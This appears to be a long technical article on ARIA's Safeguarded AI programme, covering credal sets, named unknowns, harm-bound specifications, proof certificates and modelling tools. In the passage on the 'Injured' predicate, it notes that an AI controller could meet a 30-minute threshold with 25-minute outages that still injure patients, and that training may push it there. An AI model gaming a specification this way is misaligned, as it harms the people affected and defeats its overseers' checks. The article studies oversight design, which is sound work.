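Including an unknown doesn't always create a gap between the lower and upper probabilities. Liell-Cock and Staton also model the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. If the contestant has already picked the car, the host can open either of the other two doors, and nobody knows which he favours. The lower and upper probabilities that switching wins are both 2/3, because his preference doesn't affect the result. A modeller can therefore include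 an unknown to find out whether it matters.

Credal sets can also be slow to reflect new evidence. Given an observation, Liell-Cock and Staton's method treats each extreme setting of the unknowns separately. It discards any setting that makes the observation impossible and applies the ordinary rules of conditional probability within each of the others. It never makes one surviving setting more credible than another. Fifty years without a pump failure would therefore leave the interval from 0.01 to 0.03 unchanged, since that record is possible at either end, whereas a Bayesian distribution over the same interval would shift towards 0.01. This is a good reason to use probabilities wherever evidence supports them and keep Knightian unknowns for the rest. Someone also has to decide when new evidence justifies a narrower interval.

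### A monad for both kinds

Most models describe several uncertain steps, so the language needs a rule for chaining them. A monad provides this rule. For each set *X* of definite outcomes, a monad supplies a set *M*(*X*) of uncertain outcomes, which plays the same role as *F*(*X*) in the recipe for state machines. It also includes a way to treat a definite outcome as an uncertain one, and a way to chain steps. Chaining takes an uncertain *x*, and an uncertain *y* for each possible *x*, and produces a single uncertain *y*.

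For ordinary probability, chaining uses the law of total probability, which multiplies the probability of each *x* by the probability of *y* given that *x* and adds up the results. For nondeterminism, chaining collects every *y* that some possible *x* allows. Credal sets need both operations. One picks a distribution for *x* from the first set, picks a distribution for *y* from the set belonging to each *x*, and averages the *y* distributions, weighted by the probability of each *x*. The credal set for *y* contains every distribution that can be produced this way.

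This construction, called the convex powerset of distributions monad, is one of three candidates in a footnote to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), an edition of Dalrymple's founding thesis. Another, from *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* (2021) by Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli, also covers processes that may never produce a result. It uses subprobability distributions, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, and any shortfall is the probability of no result.

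The sets in this monad are non-empty, closed, convex and "⊥-closed", as Dalrymple writes it, which means that if a distribution belongs to the set, so does any distribution made from it by lowering some probabilities and assigning the difference to "no result". Every set therefore includes the distribution in which "no result" is certain, so the lower probability of every event is 0. Upper probabilities remain informative, and they are enough for a limit on harm. But a requirement that an alarm sound at least 99 per cent of the time needs a useful lower probability, which this monad cannot provide.

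The last candidate comes from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), by the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent can learn and act when its environment is too complex to appear among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, which leaves part of the environment's behaviour unspecified. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected result over the set.

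Dalrymple wrote that Kosoy and Appel had independently discovered "much the same structure" as Mio and his colleagues, under the name "homogeneous ultracontributions". The two groups had very different aims, so their arriving at similar mathematics is some evidence that the structure is natural. He did not claim that the two structures were identical, and he listed unifying them as an open problem. He suggested using compact sets of subprobability measures, which can also describe continuous quantities.

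### Why the order of events matters

All these monads share a problem. Take a fair coin and an adversary who chooses a bit, heads or tails. If the adversary chooses first, and picks heads with probability *q*, then the probability that the coin matches the bit is

½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½

whatever *q* is. If the adversary chooses after seeing the toss, they can always match the coin or always avoid it, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

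Each answer is right in a different situation. A random password protects a system against an attacker who has to guess it, but not against one who can read it first. But the convex powerset monad gives one answer or the other depending on which step the modeller writes first. If the toss comes first, the chaining rule allows a separate choice of bit for each result of the toss, even if the modeller meant the bit not to depend on the coin.

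Ordinary probability does not have this problem because it is commutative, so independent steps give the same answer in either order. A language for joining models needs the same property because models of separate regions, placed side by side by two teams, have no natural order.

*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) shows that a poor choice of monad is not the whole problem. In its example, a program flips a fair coin. After heads, an unknown yes-or-no choice decides whether the result is red or green, and after tails, one decides whether it is red or blue. One version of the program uses the same unknown, *x*, both times, while another uses *x* after heads and a separate unknown, *y*, after tails.

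The two versions have different credal sets. With one unknown, green and blue are always equally likely, because the same choice governs both. With two unknowns, *x* can be "yes" while *y* is "no", which makes red and blue equally likely and green impossible.

However, some ordinary rules for rewriting programs turn one version into the other. One version draws a single unknown, *x*, before the toss. Commutativity lets a programmer move this draw after the toss, and another standard rule lets them copy it into both branches. Each branch now has its own draw, so the programmer can rename the one after tails to *y*. Since an unused draw has no effect, they can add a *y* to the heads branch and an *x* to the tails branch. Finally, they can move both draws back in front of the toss, which gives the version with two unknowns. Any language that obeys all these rules must therefore treat the two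 versions as equal, unless it has some other way to tell their unknowns apart.

### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton give each unknown a permanent name, separate from the variable that holds its value. Copying a draw into two branches also copies its name, and renaming a variable from *x* to *y* does not create a new unknown.

In a list of workshop questions in his thesis, Dalrymple had already raised the idea of using "variable names" to make the combined monad commutative. He noted that this would also bring the monad closer to structural causal models, in which named background causes help determine what people observe. Staton presented the work at the Birmingham meeting in March 2024, where Dalrymple reported that the programme's community had found a commutative monad for both kinds of uncertainty.

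Formally, if *A* is the set of names in a model, an uncertain outcome is a function

2^*A* → *D*(*X*)

where 2^*A* is the set of all ways to answer yes or no to each name, and *D*(*X*) is the set of distributions over *X*. The function gives one ordinary distribution for each setting of the unknowns. To recover the credal set, one takes all these distributions and their mixtures.

In the example of the coin and the adversary, using a single name for the adversary's bit gives a function whose value is ½ for heads and ½ for tails, regardless of which line the modeller writes first. If the adversary sees the coin, the modeller uses one name for the bit chosen after heads and another for the bit chosen after tails.

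| Bit after heads | Bit after tails | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 1 |
| Heads | Heads | ½ |
| Tails | Tails | ½ |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |

The range is again from 0 to 1, but it now comes from an explicit statement about what the adversary can know, and an auditor can find and question that statement.

Liell-Cock and Staton prove two theorems about the method. First, chaining steps with names never gives a larger credal set than chaining them in the convex powerset monad, and sometimes gives a smaller one, so the bounds are at least as tight. Second, the language cannot treat any more programs as equal without either equating different credal sets or losing the rules of composition. A language that avoids both problems therefore has to keep the distinctions that the names make.

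The tighter bounds are valid only if the names are assigned correctly. A modeller who uses one name for an adversary who can see the coin will prove that the probability of a match is ½, when it could be 1. The unnamed monad, with the toss written first, would have given a more cautious answer. Auditors therefore have to check which unknowns share a name as well as how wide the intervals are.

### From theory to software

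In 2026 Liell-Cock and Staton, funded by ARIA among others, turned the theory into IMP, a small programming language written in about 1,200 lines of Haskell. It includes a coin whose bias lies between two stated limits, so an engineer could write the pump and the alarm as two such coins with different names. The compiler rejects a program if two parts that run one after the other use the same name, and the programmer has to rename one. This prevents teams from linking their unknowns by accident.

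Other researchers have worked on the same problem. Ralph Sarkis, who co-developed the earlier monad, and Fabio Zanasi studied the named version in 2025 using string diagrams, a graphical notation for composition. Tobias Gürtler and Benjamin Kaminski developed noDice (2026), a language with unnamed unknowns. Liell-Cock and Staton describe its algorithms as state-of-the-art, but note that commutativity and other common rules for rewriting programs do not hold in it.

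IMP translates a program into a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each node represents a yes-or-no question. To find the probability of an outcome, the software multiplies the weights along each path that leads to it, then adds the products. An ordinary coin has fixed weights, such as 0.3 and 0.7, but the software leaves a Knightian coin's weights open until it calculates the bounds. Existing tools for ordinary probabilistic programs need very little change to work this way.

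The exact method can be slow because it tries every combination of the unknowns' highest and lowest values, so *k* unknowns require 2ᵏ calculations. The pump and alarm example needs four, but 20 unknowns need about a million. Computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so researchers do not expect to find a method that is always fast.

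One of IMP's two faster methods starts with intermediate values for the unknowns and repeatedly adjusts them in whichever direction makes the result worse. It can settle on a bad case that is not the worst one, which would make the reported bound on harm too low. In tests on a version of Ellsberg's urn with more colours, the method stayed accurate only up to nine colours. It is useful for finding problems but cannot support a guarantee by itself. On a scale of verification methods, Dalrymple's thesis places adversarial searches for the worst case at level 7 and sound upper bounds at level 9.

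The other method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper value through the whole calculation in a single pass. It is fast because it does not track whether two occurrences of an unknown are the same, which is the information the names were meant to preserve. The resulting bound is always sound, but losing this information often makes it loose. Liell-Cock and Staton show this with their coloured outcomes, scoring red as 0, green as 10 and blue as −10. With one unknown, green and blue are equally likely, so the expected score is exactly 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of the unknown as separate and gives a range from −5 to 5.

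This choice between safe and informative bounds will matter more for the programme's intended models than for these examples. A national grid has far more than 20 uncertain components, so exact enumeration is infeasible, and verifiers will have to exploit the structure of each model or accept looser bounds. IMP also handles only discrete outcomes, while the programme aims to represent continuous and even infinite-dimensional states. The IMP paper describes continuous distributions as a further challenge. In May 2026, Ammann still described the move from probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic models" as part of the frontier the programme was trying to advance.

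### Unknowns that nobody represented

Suppose the pump and the alarm share a power supply, and the model leaves this out. The engineers tested the alarm on a bench with its own supply, where it caught at least 90 per cent of failures. In the plant, a power cut stops both the pump and the alarm. If every pump failure comes from a power cut, the alarm never catches one, and the probability of harm can reach 0.03. This is ten times the proven bound of 0.003, even though every step of the proof follows from the stated intervals. The error is in the correspondence between the model and the plant, because *a* stands for the alarm's reliability on the bench and the reader takes it to be the reliability in the plant.

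The language can easily represent the shared supply once someone thinks of it. Let *s* be the share of pump failures that come from power cuts. The alarm misses all of these and a fraction 1 − *a* of the rest, so the probability of harm is

*p*(*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*))

If *s* is completely unknown, the upper probability is 0.03. If the engineers know from maintenance records that *s* is at most 0.1, the upper probability falls to 0.0057, which is still nearly twice the original bound. Both guarantees are weaker than the original, but they account for power cuts.

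Credal sets and names cover only the unknowns that someone has represented, so more elaborate mathematics for those unknowns would not have revealed the omission. An auditor might ask what powers the alarm, and a runtime monitor might detect that the two devices fail together. But critics doubt that people can find enough of these hidden causes in a complex system to make its model sound.

Engineers could also add a general allowance for anything they have missed. If the model is wrong in some harmful way with probability at most δ, the bound on harm becomes 0.003(1 − δ) + δ. To keep this below 0.004, they would need to show that δ is no more than about one in a thousand. Like the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation, δ has to come from outside the model, because it includes the chance that the engineers left the power supply out of the model.

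## Specifications and proofs

Once engineers have a world model, they can state what must not happen in it. In Dalrymple's founding thesis, a specification is a claim about the probabilities of trajectories, where a trajectory is one complete course of events that the model allows. For example, a simple specification might require that a power grid's frequency almost never leave its safe band. Dalrymple's own example concerns injury to people and compares what happens when an AI acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

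### The harm bound

In the first edition of the thesis, ARIA (2024) printed the requirement as

E_{ω∼Ω}( ∃*v*:*V* Harmed(*v*)(WorldModel(*S* ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(*v*)(WorldModel(*S* ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

The revised edition calls the predicate "Injured", which is clearer because someone can be injured without the AI having harmed them.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | One way of settling everything the model leaves open, such as weather, faults and demand |
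| Ω | The space of all such resolutions, with a probability distribution; ω∼Ω means that ω is drawn from it |
| *S* | The slot in the world model where a controller goes |
| WorldModel(*S* ↦ AIController)(ω) | The trajectory that results when the AI fills the slot and the unknowns take the values in ω |
| WorldModel(*S* ↦ DoNothing)(ω) | The trajectory for the same ω when an inactive controller fills the slot |
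| ∃*v*:*V* | There is at least one person *v* in the set *V* |
| Injured(*v*) | A test that is true of a trajectory if *v* suffers an injury in it |
| ∧, ¬ | "And", "not" |
| E | The average over Ω, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, which gives the probability that it is true |

There must be less than a one in 10,000 chance that someone suffers an injury they would have avoided if the AI had done nothing, with all unknown factors the same.

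Suppose an AI controls the switches of a local electricity network and can disconnect a street to protect the rest from overload. One resident of that street depends on an electric ventilator.

| Resolution | AI acts | AI does nothing | Does the bound count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁: a storm brings down the line | Injured | Injured | No |
| ω₂: the line holds, but the AI disconnects the street | Injured | Unharmed | Yes |

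If ω₁ has probability 0.001, ω₂ has probability 0.00005, and no other case involves injury, the resident's total risk is 0.00105. The bound counts only the 0.00005 from ω₂, so the AI passes. Under a limit of one in 10,000 on all injuries, every controller that cannot stop storm damage would fail, including one that does nothing.

The formula counts the harm an AI causes without subtracting the harm it prevents. A second AI that reroutes power in half of the storms but disconnects the street in calm weather with probability 0.0002 would lower the resident's total risk from 0.001 to 0.0007. It would still fail, because 0.0002 is over the limit.

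The result also depends on which injuries occur in both trajectories, and experiments cannot measure this. Suppose a large trial finds that 1 per cent of people suffer an injury with the AI and 1 per cent without it. If the same people would be hurt either way, the harm counted under the bound is zero. If they are different people, it is the full 1 per cent for a person drawn at random. More data will not show which case holds, because nobody can go through both arms of the trial. The answer has to come from the model's causal structure, and auditors have to judge whether that structure is right.

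The printed formula averages over a single distribution, but many of the programme's models will have a set of distributions. ARIA's call for theory proposals therefore defines correctness as keeping the probability of harm within the limit for every model in a class. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple added adversarial minimisation and regret to the operations a specification language needs. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best available action. He pointed to a decision rule that gives each candidate distribution a weight and minimises the worst weighted expected regret. Evidence can lower the weight of a distribution that predicts badly, which is not possible with an unweighted set.

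### What a definition of harm must settle

Dalrymple also referred readers to work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and his colleagues on quantifying harm. A formal definition of harm has to settle several questions that ordinary speech leaves open, and the choice of baseline may be the most important. If an AI already runs the network, "doing nothing" could mean that it shuts down, that it leaves every switch as it is, or that human operators take over. If the baseline is shutting down, and that would black out the city, the resident is injured in the baseline and the formula doesn't count anything the AI does to her. The requirement would therefore be weaker for an AI the city depended on heavily than for one it could do without.

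Timing causes a related problem. Suppose the AI disconnects the street at noon, and a storm would have brought down the line at one o'clock. The formula does not count the injury, although most people would say that the AI caused it. Modellers could replace "injured" with "injured by half past twelve", but then they have to choose the time. The formula also omits the period that the whole requirement covers, which they have to specify because a risk of one in 10,000 per hour is much greater than the same risk per decade.

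Failures to help are another difficult case. If the AI detects that the resident's backup battery is flat and warns nobody, the formula does not count the failure, because an inactive controller would not have warned anyone either. Leaving out such failures may be reasonable for a switching controller, but not for a medical monitor whose job is to raise the alarm.

The definition must also specify how to add up harm to different people. The formula counts a trajectory once whether it has one victim or 10,000, so it treats a small accident and a disaster alike. Its limit can also be very strict for a large population. If each of a million people independently has a one in a billion chance of being harmed, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is about one in 1,000, ten times the limit. Engineers could instead limit the expected number of victims, but this would permit a policy that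 puts all the risk on one neighbourhood. A separate limit on each person's risk would prevent that.

### The predicate "Injured"

Modellers define "Injured" in the same language as the dynamics, using variables that the model already contains. A model of an electricity network doesn't represent patients' bodies, so they might define Injured(*v*) as "*v*'s ventilator has had no power for more than 30 minutes". The proof then covers only how long ventilators go without power. If some patients come to harm after ten minutes, an AI that disconnects streets for 25 minutes at a time can meet the specification while injuring them. Training may well push an AI towards this behaviour if short disconnections save money. If the set *V* comes from a register of ventilator users, it may also leave out a patient who moved to the street last week.

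A cautiously broad definition of injury, such as more than one minute without power, can weaken the requirement, because the predicate appears twice in the formula, the second time after "not". If old wiring cuts the resident's power for two minutes every evening, whatever the AI does, she counts as injured in the baseline, and the formula does not count a six-hour outage that the AI causes. Modellers can avoid this by using a broad predicate for the trajectory with the AI and a narrow one for the baseline. As long as real injury lies between the two, the formula counts every real case and perhaps some extra ones.

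### The dispute over adequate specifications

Some critics believe that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Dalrymple listed this claim among those the programme set out to challenge. The critics worry that people value many things they cannot put into words, and that a system optimising for an incomplete description may sacrifice whatever the description leaves out.

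In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a handful of limited tasks such as supplying clean water, to give humanity more time, instead of trying to specify value. This leaves much less to write down. However, "catastrophe" also needs a definition in terms of model variables, and a list of catastrophes cannot include those nobody has thought of.

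In the 2026 thesis, Ammann responds to this difficulty by treating specification as a continuing process. Ammann wants tools that help people express requirements that are tacit, partial or divided among several parties, and workflows in which teams revise their specifications as they learn. Ammann also thinks the people affected should deliberate about how much risk is acceptable. For scientific models, where experts may disagree about the causes at work, Ammann suggests that the target may have to shift from correctness to consistency.

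Revision works when mistakes are small and visible, as when patients complain about 25-minute disconnections. It protects much less against mistakes that first appear in a disaster. Ammann's answer is most convincing for software, where a narrow guarantee can be valuable, such as one that a program never writes outside its own memory. In a DARPA programme, formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Engineers can evidently write some specifications worth proving, but resistance to hacking is much easier to define than the absence of injury.

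### How a certificate works

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. To show that 8,051 is not prime, for example, a program can supply the factors 83 and 97, and the checker only has to multiply them, no matter how the program found them. Dalrymple wanted untrusted AI systems to search for safety proofs in the same way, leaving the checking to a program simple enough for engineers to verify.

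The claims that ARIA wants certificates to establish typically have the form

for all θ in Θ: *l*(θ) ≤ *P*( *B*(*x*(*t*₁(θ)), θ) | *A*(*x*(*t*₀(θ)), θ) ) ≤ *u*(θ)

Here *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, and θ is a parameter such as the size of a fault. The claim is that if condition *A* holds at time *t*₀, the probability that condition *B* holds at time *t*₁ lies between *l* and *u*, whatever the value of θ.

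Barrier certificates can prove the simplest such claims, in which the probability of leaving a safe region is zero. Let *y* be the difference between the grid's frequency and 50 hertz. A fleet of batteries absorbs 800 megawatts for every hertz above 50 and supplies the same amount for every hertz below. In the earlier toy grid model, this gives

d*y*/d*t* = −0.1*y* + *w*

where *w* is the effect of any imbalance between generation and demand. The engineers assume that the imbalance never exceeds 320 megawatts in either direction, which keeps *w* between −0.04 and 0.04, but they assign no probabilities to it. The frequency starts within 0.2 hertz of 50 and must never be more than 0.5 hertz away. An AI proposes the function

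*g*(*y*) = *y*² − 0.25

and the checker tests three conditions:

- *g* is negative at every starting state. Since *y* is at most 0.2 in size, *g* is at most 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21.
- *g* is positive at every unsafe state, because *y*² is above 0.25 there.
- *g* is falling wherever it equals zero. Its rate of change is 2*y*(−0.1*y* + *w*), or −0.2*y*² + 2*yw*. When *y* is 0.5 or −0.5, this is at most −0.05 + 0.04 = −0.01.

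The frequency changes continuously, so it could become unsafe only if *g* rose through zero, which the last condition rules out. This short calculation covers infinitely many starting states and every pattern of imbalance within the limit. If the imbalance could reach 480 megawatts, the last figure would be +0.01 and the checker would reject the certificate. The system would in fact be unsafe in this case, because a constant imbalance of that size pushes *y* towards 0.6. In general, though, a rejected certificate may only mean that the AI needs to find a better function.

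If a neural network controls the batteries, it must absorb more than 320 megawatts when *y* is 0.5 and supply more than 320 when *y* is −0.5. The checker needs to examine the network at only these two points because the model has one variable. With a thousand variables, the boundary is a surface with infinitely many points, and the prover has to bound the network's output at all of them. Dalrymple envisaged using logical arguments to divide an unbounded state space into finitely many compact cases, then proving a numerical bound for each.

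Engineers can sometimes avoid proving anything about the main controller. In a "black-box simplex" design, a verifier approves an action only if a simpler backup controller could still recover afterwards. Suppose the main AI proposes supplying 1,000 megawatts for the next second, with the battery rule above as the backup. The worst possible imbalance would raise *y* by 0.165. If *y* is now 0.3, it will stay below 0.5 and the verifier accepts the command. If *y* is 0.4, it could reach 0.565, so the backup takes over. Each approved action leaves the system in a state from which the backup can recover, so engineers can prove safety by induction.

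Probabilities above zero need a different kind of certificate. Suppose a hospital generator has six barrels of fuel, and each day the stock falls by one barrel with probability 1/11 or rises by one with probability 10/11. Let *W*(*r*) = 10⁻ʳ, where *r* is the number of barrels. The expected value of *W* tomorrow is

(1/11) × 10 × *W*(*r*) + (10/11) × *W*(*r*)/10 = *W*(*r*)

so on average *W* does not rise. It is never negative, and it equals 1 when the fuel runs out. The probability that it ever reaches 1 is therefore no greater than its starting value, 10⁻⁶. In the same way, a gambler who starts a series of fair games with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a one in a million chance of reaching £1m. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never rises a supermartingale, and ARIA's list of useful certificates includes one method named after it, the reach-avoid supermartingale.

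Dalrymple was unsure whether AI could find such proofs for realistic systems, so the revised thesis also allows a weaker certificate. It records a randomised calculation whose estimates approach the right probability as it runs longer. The checker confirms that each step is valid and that the random numbers came from a public source, so the AI could not have chosen numbers that favoured its answer.

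### Composing guarantees

Different teams will write different parts of a large model, so they need a way to combine their proofs. In one proposal, which fits the programme's double-category approach, satisfying a specification is a map between "spans" of behaviours. Let *R* be the set of a component's possible behaviours. One function maps each behaviour in *R* to its history of inputs, and another maps it to its history of outputs. A set with two such functions is a span.

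A specification is another span over the same histories, made from a set *Q* of acceptable behaviours. The component satisfies the specification if there is a function from *R* to *Q* that leaves every input and output history unchanged. For the batteries, *Q* would contain every behaviour in which the frequency stays in its band, and every behaviour in which the imbalance exceeds 320 megawatts, since the engineers promised nothing in that case.

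Joining two components means keeping the pairs of behaviours in which the first component's output matches the second's input. If each component satisfies its specification, a function can replace both behaviours in every pair with acceptable ones. The replacement doesn't change the histories, so the behaviours still match, and the joined system satisfies the joined specification.

The harm bound does not fit this pattern directly, because it compares two trajectories. Modellers can instead run two copies of the world model with the same ω, one with the AI and one without, and write a specification for the pair. This doubles the size of the model, and they still need extra structure to handle probabilities.

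Proofs of stability can be harder to combine. They often use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else and always falling as the system moves. For the battery grid with no imbalance, *y*² is such a function. Now take two regions whose disturbances spill over into each other:

d*y*₁/d*t* = −0.1*y*₁ + *cy*₂

d*y*₂/d*t* = −0.1*y*₂ + *cy*₁

Each region is stable by itself. The sum *y*₁² + *y*₂² changes at a rate of at most −(0.2 − 2*c*)(*y*₁² + *y*₂²), so it is a Lyapunov function for the whole grid when *c* is below 0.1. When *c* is 0.15, equal disturbances in the two regions reinforce each other and grow, even though each team has a valid proof for its own region.

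Teams can handle such connections between regions with assume-guarantee reasoning. Each team proves that its region's frequency stays within 0.5 hertz of normal, assuming its neighbour's does too. With *c* = 0.05, a region at the edge of this band pulls itself back at 0.05 hertz per second, while its neighbour pushes it outwards at no more than 0.025 hertz per second. This seemingly circular argument is valid here because both regions start inside the band and neither can be the first to leave.

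Capucci and Myers use assume-guarantee reasoning to combine Lyapunov functions in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, the April 2026 paper on Ammann's reading list. This reasoning could also make proofs easier to maintain, since a team that replaces one region's controller may only have to prove that region's guarantee again. In its call, ARIA had asked for small changes in a system to require only small changes in its certificates.

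### What remains in the trust base

Once a checker has accepted a certificate, people don't have to trust the AI that found it. They still have to trust the checker and its axioms, but engineers can keep this trusted part small and examine it closely.

The controller in use must also be the one that was verified. A proof may treat a neural network as an exact function of real numbers, whereas a computer rounds its calculations. Dalrymple's stretch goal for the infrastructure strand was a compiler that would give high assurance that the running program computes the verified function. A regulator who receives a company's certificate also needs a reason to believe that it applies to the product on sale, which Ammann lists among the problems for the sociotechnical strand.

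The specification and the world model also stay in the trust base. The specification includes the 30-minute threshold, the list of patients, the choice of baseline and the limit of one in 10,000. The fuel certificate depends on a world model in which the hospital can store any amount of fuel. If the tank holds only six barrels, the chance of running out within a year is roughly one in 4,000, not one in a million, and the tank is certain to run dry eventually. Every correct checker will still accept the certificate, because it is valid for the original model.

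AI systems can also re-enter the trust base by helping to write the models and specifications. A checker would detect an AI's false step in the fuel proof, but it would not detect that the AI had left the size of the tank out of the model. Anyone relying on the guarantee would then have to trust the AI's draft or the people who reviewed it.

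## How people and AI systems write and audit the models

The programme's interaction strand builds tools for people and AI systems to write models together. These tools should also help people catch omissions like the missing fuel tank. An auditor has three separate tasks: to understand the text, to judge whether it says what the people responsible intended, and to judge whether it is true of the real system. For example, a specification might say that the hospital runs out of fuel when its stock reaches zero. That sentence is easy to understand and may be what the engineers meant, but it is false if the generator's pump cannot reach the last barrel.

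### From intent to an approved model

Dalrymple wanted a tool that domain experts with no mathematical training could use to develop and refine models.

The hospital wants an AI controller to order fuel for its backup generator, and the facilities manager's only requirement is that "we can't run out in a power cut". An AI assistant first asks how long a power cut the hospital should plan for, how late a delivery can be in a storm, and whether an empty tank matters while the mains supply is working. The manager may have to ask the fuel company or the ward staff for the answers.

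The assistant then drafts a stock-flow diagram. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as fuel in the tank, and flows such as deliveries and daily use raise or lower it. Ammann wants users to move freely between informal descriptions, diagrams and formal text. Software can draw a diagram from formal text by fixed rules, so the two always agree. In an example from *AI-Assisted Modeling* (2025), a large language model (LLM) wrote a controller for a steam boiler in SCCharts, a language for safety-critical systems, and a tool drew the diagram automatically. The controller was incomplete, but it gave the modeller a starting point. An LLM's English summary is less dependable than such a diagram, because it may mention a limit that the formal text lacks.

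Next, the facilities engineer reviews sample trajectories from the draft, which is the earlier fuel model. The model starts with six barrels and gains one ten times as often as it loses one. After 30 days the average stock is about 30 barrels. The engineer knows that the tank holds six and sees the mistake at once, although nothing in the formal text looked wrong.

The assistant can also suggest invariants, which are statements that should always hold, such as "the stock never exceeds the tank's capacity". In the case study in *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI reviewed a simulation's specification before anyone generated code. The human designer had the high-level invariants in mind, and the AI often proposed correct and useful lower-level ones.

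Once the engineer adds the limit of six barrels, the old proof fails. It relied on the quantity *W*(*r*) = 10⁻ʳ, where *r* is the number of barrels, never rising on average. But a full tank cannot take another barrel, so the expected value of *W* on the following day is

(1/11) × 10 × *W*(6) + (10/11) × *W*(6) = (20/11) × *W*(6)

The checker rejects the certificate and returns the case where the tank is full as a counterexample. The assistant can explain that the proof assumed deliveries that the tank had no room for.

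Counterexamples from real tools often have many steps, and people take a long time to learn to read them. The newsletter Computer Things reported that Claude could accurately explain sequences of more than 20 steps and condense ten steps into a sentence, but that Claude repeatedly invented invalid commands when asked to run the checking tool. This is one practitioner's experience, but explaining a counterexample is a fairly safe task for an LLM because the reader can check the explanation against the steps.

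The hospital now has to revise either the system or the requirement. It could buy a larger tank, arrange faster deliveries, or accept a risk of roughly one in 4,000 per year. Whoever has the authority then approves a particular version of the model, specification and proof.

### What the cancelled strand was to supply

The machine-learning strand was to build most of the assistant in this example. One of Dalrymple's four objectives for the strand was to fine-tune, or further train, AI systems of roughly human ability to translate between ordinary and formal language and to help scientists and engineers describe a system and its requirements.

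| Planned ability | What it could do for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Extract data from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts | Read the tank's capacity from its drawing |
| Fill in and combine probabilistic models | Estimate daily fuel use and join it to a model of deliveries |
| Find and repair inconsistent data | Flag a day when the log shows more fuel than the tank can hold |
| Learn from measurements over time | Adjust the estimates after a winter of readings |
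| Extract models from papers or propose them from data | Adapt a published model of power cuts |
| Discuss parts of a model with people or other AI systems | Ask why the draft has no limit on storage |

Since ARIA cancelled the strand, the programme has relied on general frontier models for these jobs. Evidence from software suggests that they can do much of the drafting. *Specula* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write formal models of existing system code without human help. Its developers conclude that a reliable method can be built from individually unreliable agents. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a Microsoft Research survey from Ammann's reading list, reports a test on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects. LLMs wrote postconditions, which are conditions that a program's output must satisfy, and these caught one bug in eight.

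An agent modelling a program can read the code and run it, but an agent modelling a hospital's fuel supply depends on logs, drawings and what people tell it. A system's existing behaviour can also mislead an agent about what people want. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) investigates whether LLMs follow the written requirement or the actual program when the program is faulty. Similarly, if the hospital has often let its tank run low, an AI that infers the rules from old logs may treat a nearly empty tank as normal.

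Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help the programme depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. The same AI system might draft the specification, summarise it in English and choose the test cases. If it has misunderstood the manager, all three may contain the same mistake, and the summary will seem to confirm the draft. Using a different AI system to choose the test cases would help if it does not share the misunderstanding.

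### Storage that supports an audit

Engineers often keep models in text files and use software such as Git to merge their changes. Git compares files line by line, so it can combine two edits that are each sensible but contradict each other. Suppose one engineer lowers the tank's capacity in the model from six barrels to four, while another raises the minimum reserve from three to five. If the numbers are far enough apart in the file, Git will merge both edits, and the model will require a reserve that the tank cannot hold.

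Ammann wants the programme's infrastructure to store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text. In such a database, the capacity would be stored as a property of the tank, and a rule would state that the reserve may not exceed it. Users could still try out changes in separate versions, called branches, but if a merge failed, the database would identify the rule that the combined version breaks. If the tank's capacity changed, a reviewer could look up which proofs depend on it and examine only those.

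The database would record how each version came about, including branches that failed. An auditor could find out who changed the capacity, whether an AI agent proposed the change and what else the team tried. This is useful when the final model looks reasonable but someone removed an inconvenient assumption from an earlier version.

Some changes would need a proof before the database accepted them. An engineer could try a four-barrel tank on a private branch, but could not merge it into the approved version without a new certificate. Ammann aims for every theorem in the database to be true, provided the proof checker and its axioms are correct.

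Ink & Switch, a software research lab, is building part of this infrastructure. Its *collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding ai* sets out three goals for 30 months of work. GAIOS will be a shared workspace for people and LLMs on safety-critical tasks, Geolog will provide auditable data structures, and Clearcut will help the programme's mathematicians with their research. The lab already develops Automerge, which merges copies of a document that people have edited separately.

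In November 2025, Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* described the workspace as a common base for connecting other teams' modelling and simulation tools. It included an early access-control system, Keyhive, and the lab had made a video of a prototype document-sharing menu. The lab promised to release the source code over the following year. It was still working on end-to-end encryption and on stopping people who had lost access from adding backdated edits, which would make the record of who changed a model unreliable for an audit.

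The same update cites Godot, a video game engine, as an example of the trouble with text files. Godot stores its scenes as text, and ordinary version control can break the relationships within them so badly that a project will not open. A bad merge in a safety model could be harder to notice, because the file might still open and run.

### CatColab

CatColab, Topos Institute's web tool, is the easiest part of the programme to try. In *CatColab*, Patterson (2024) announced it as an open-source project that would make category-theoretic modelling languages accessible to more people. Users work in notebooks, where they choose a language such as Petri nets or stock-flow diagrams and declare the parts of their model. They can explain each term in plain English next to its formal declaration, so an auditor can examine whether the two correspond.

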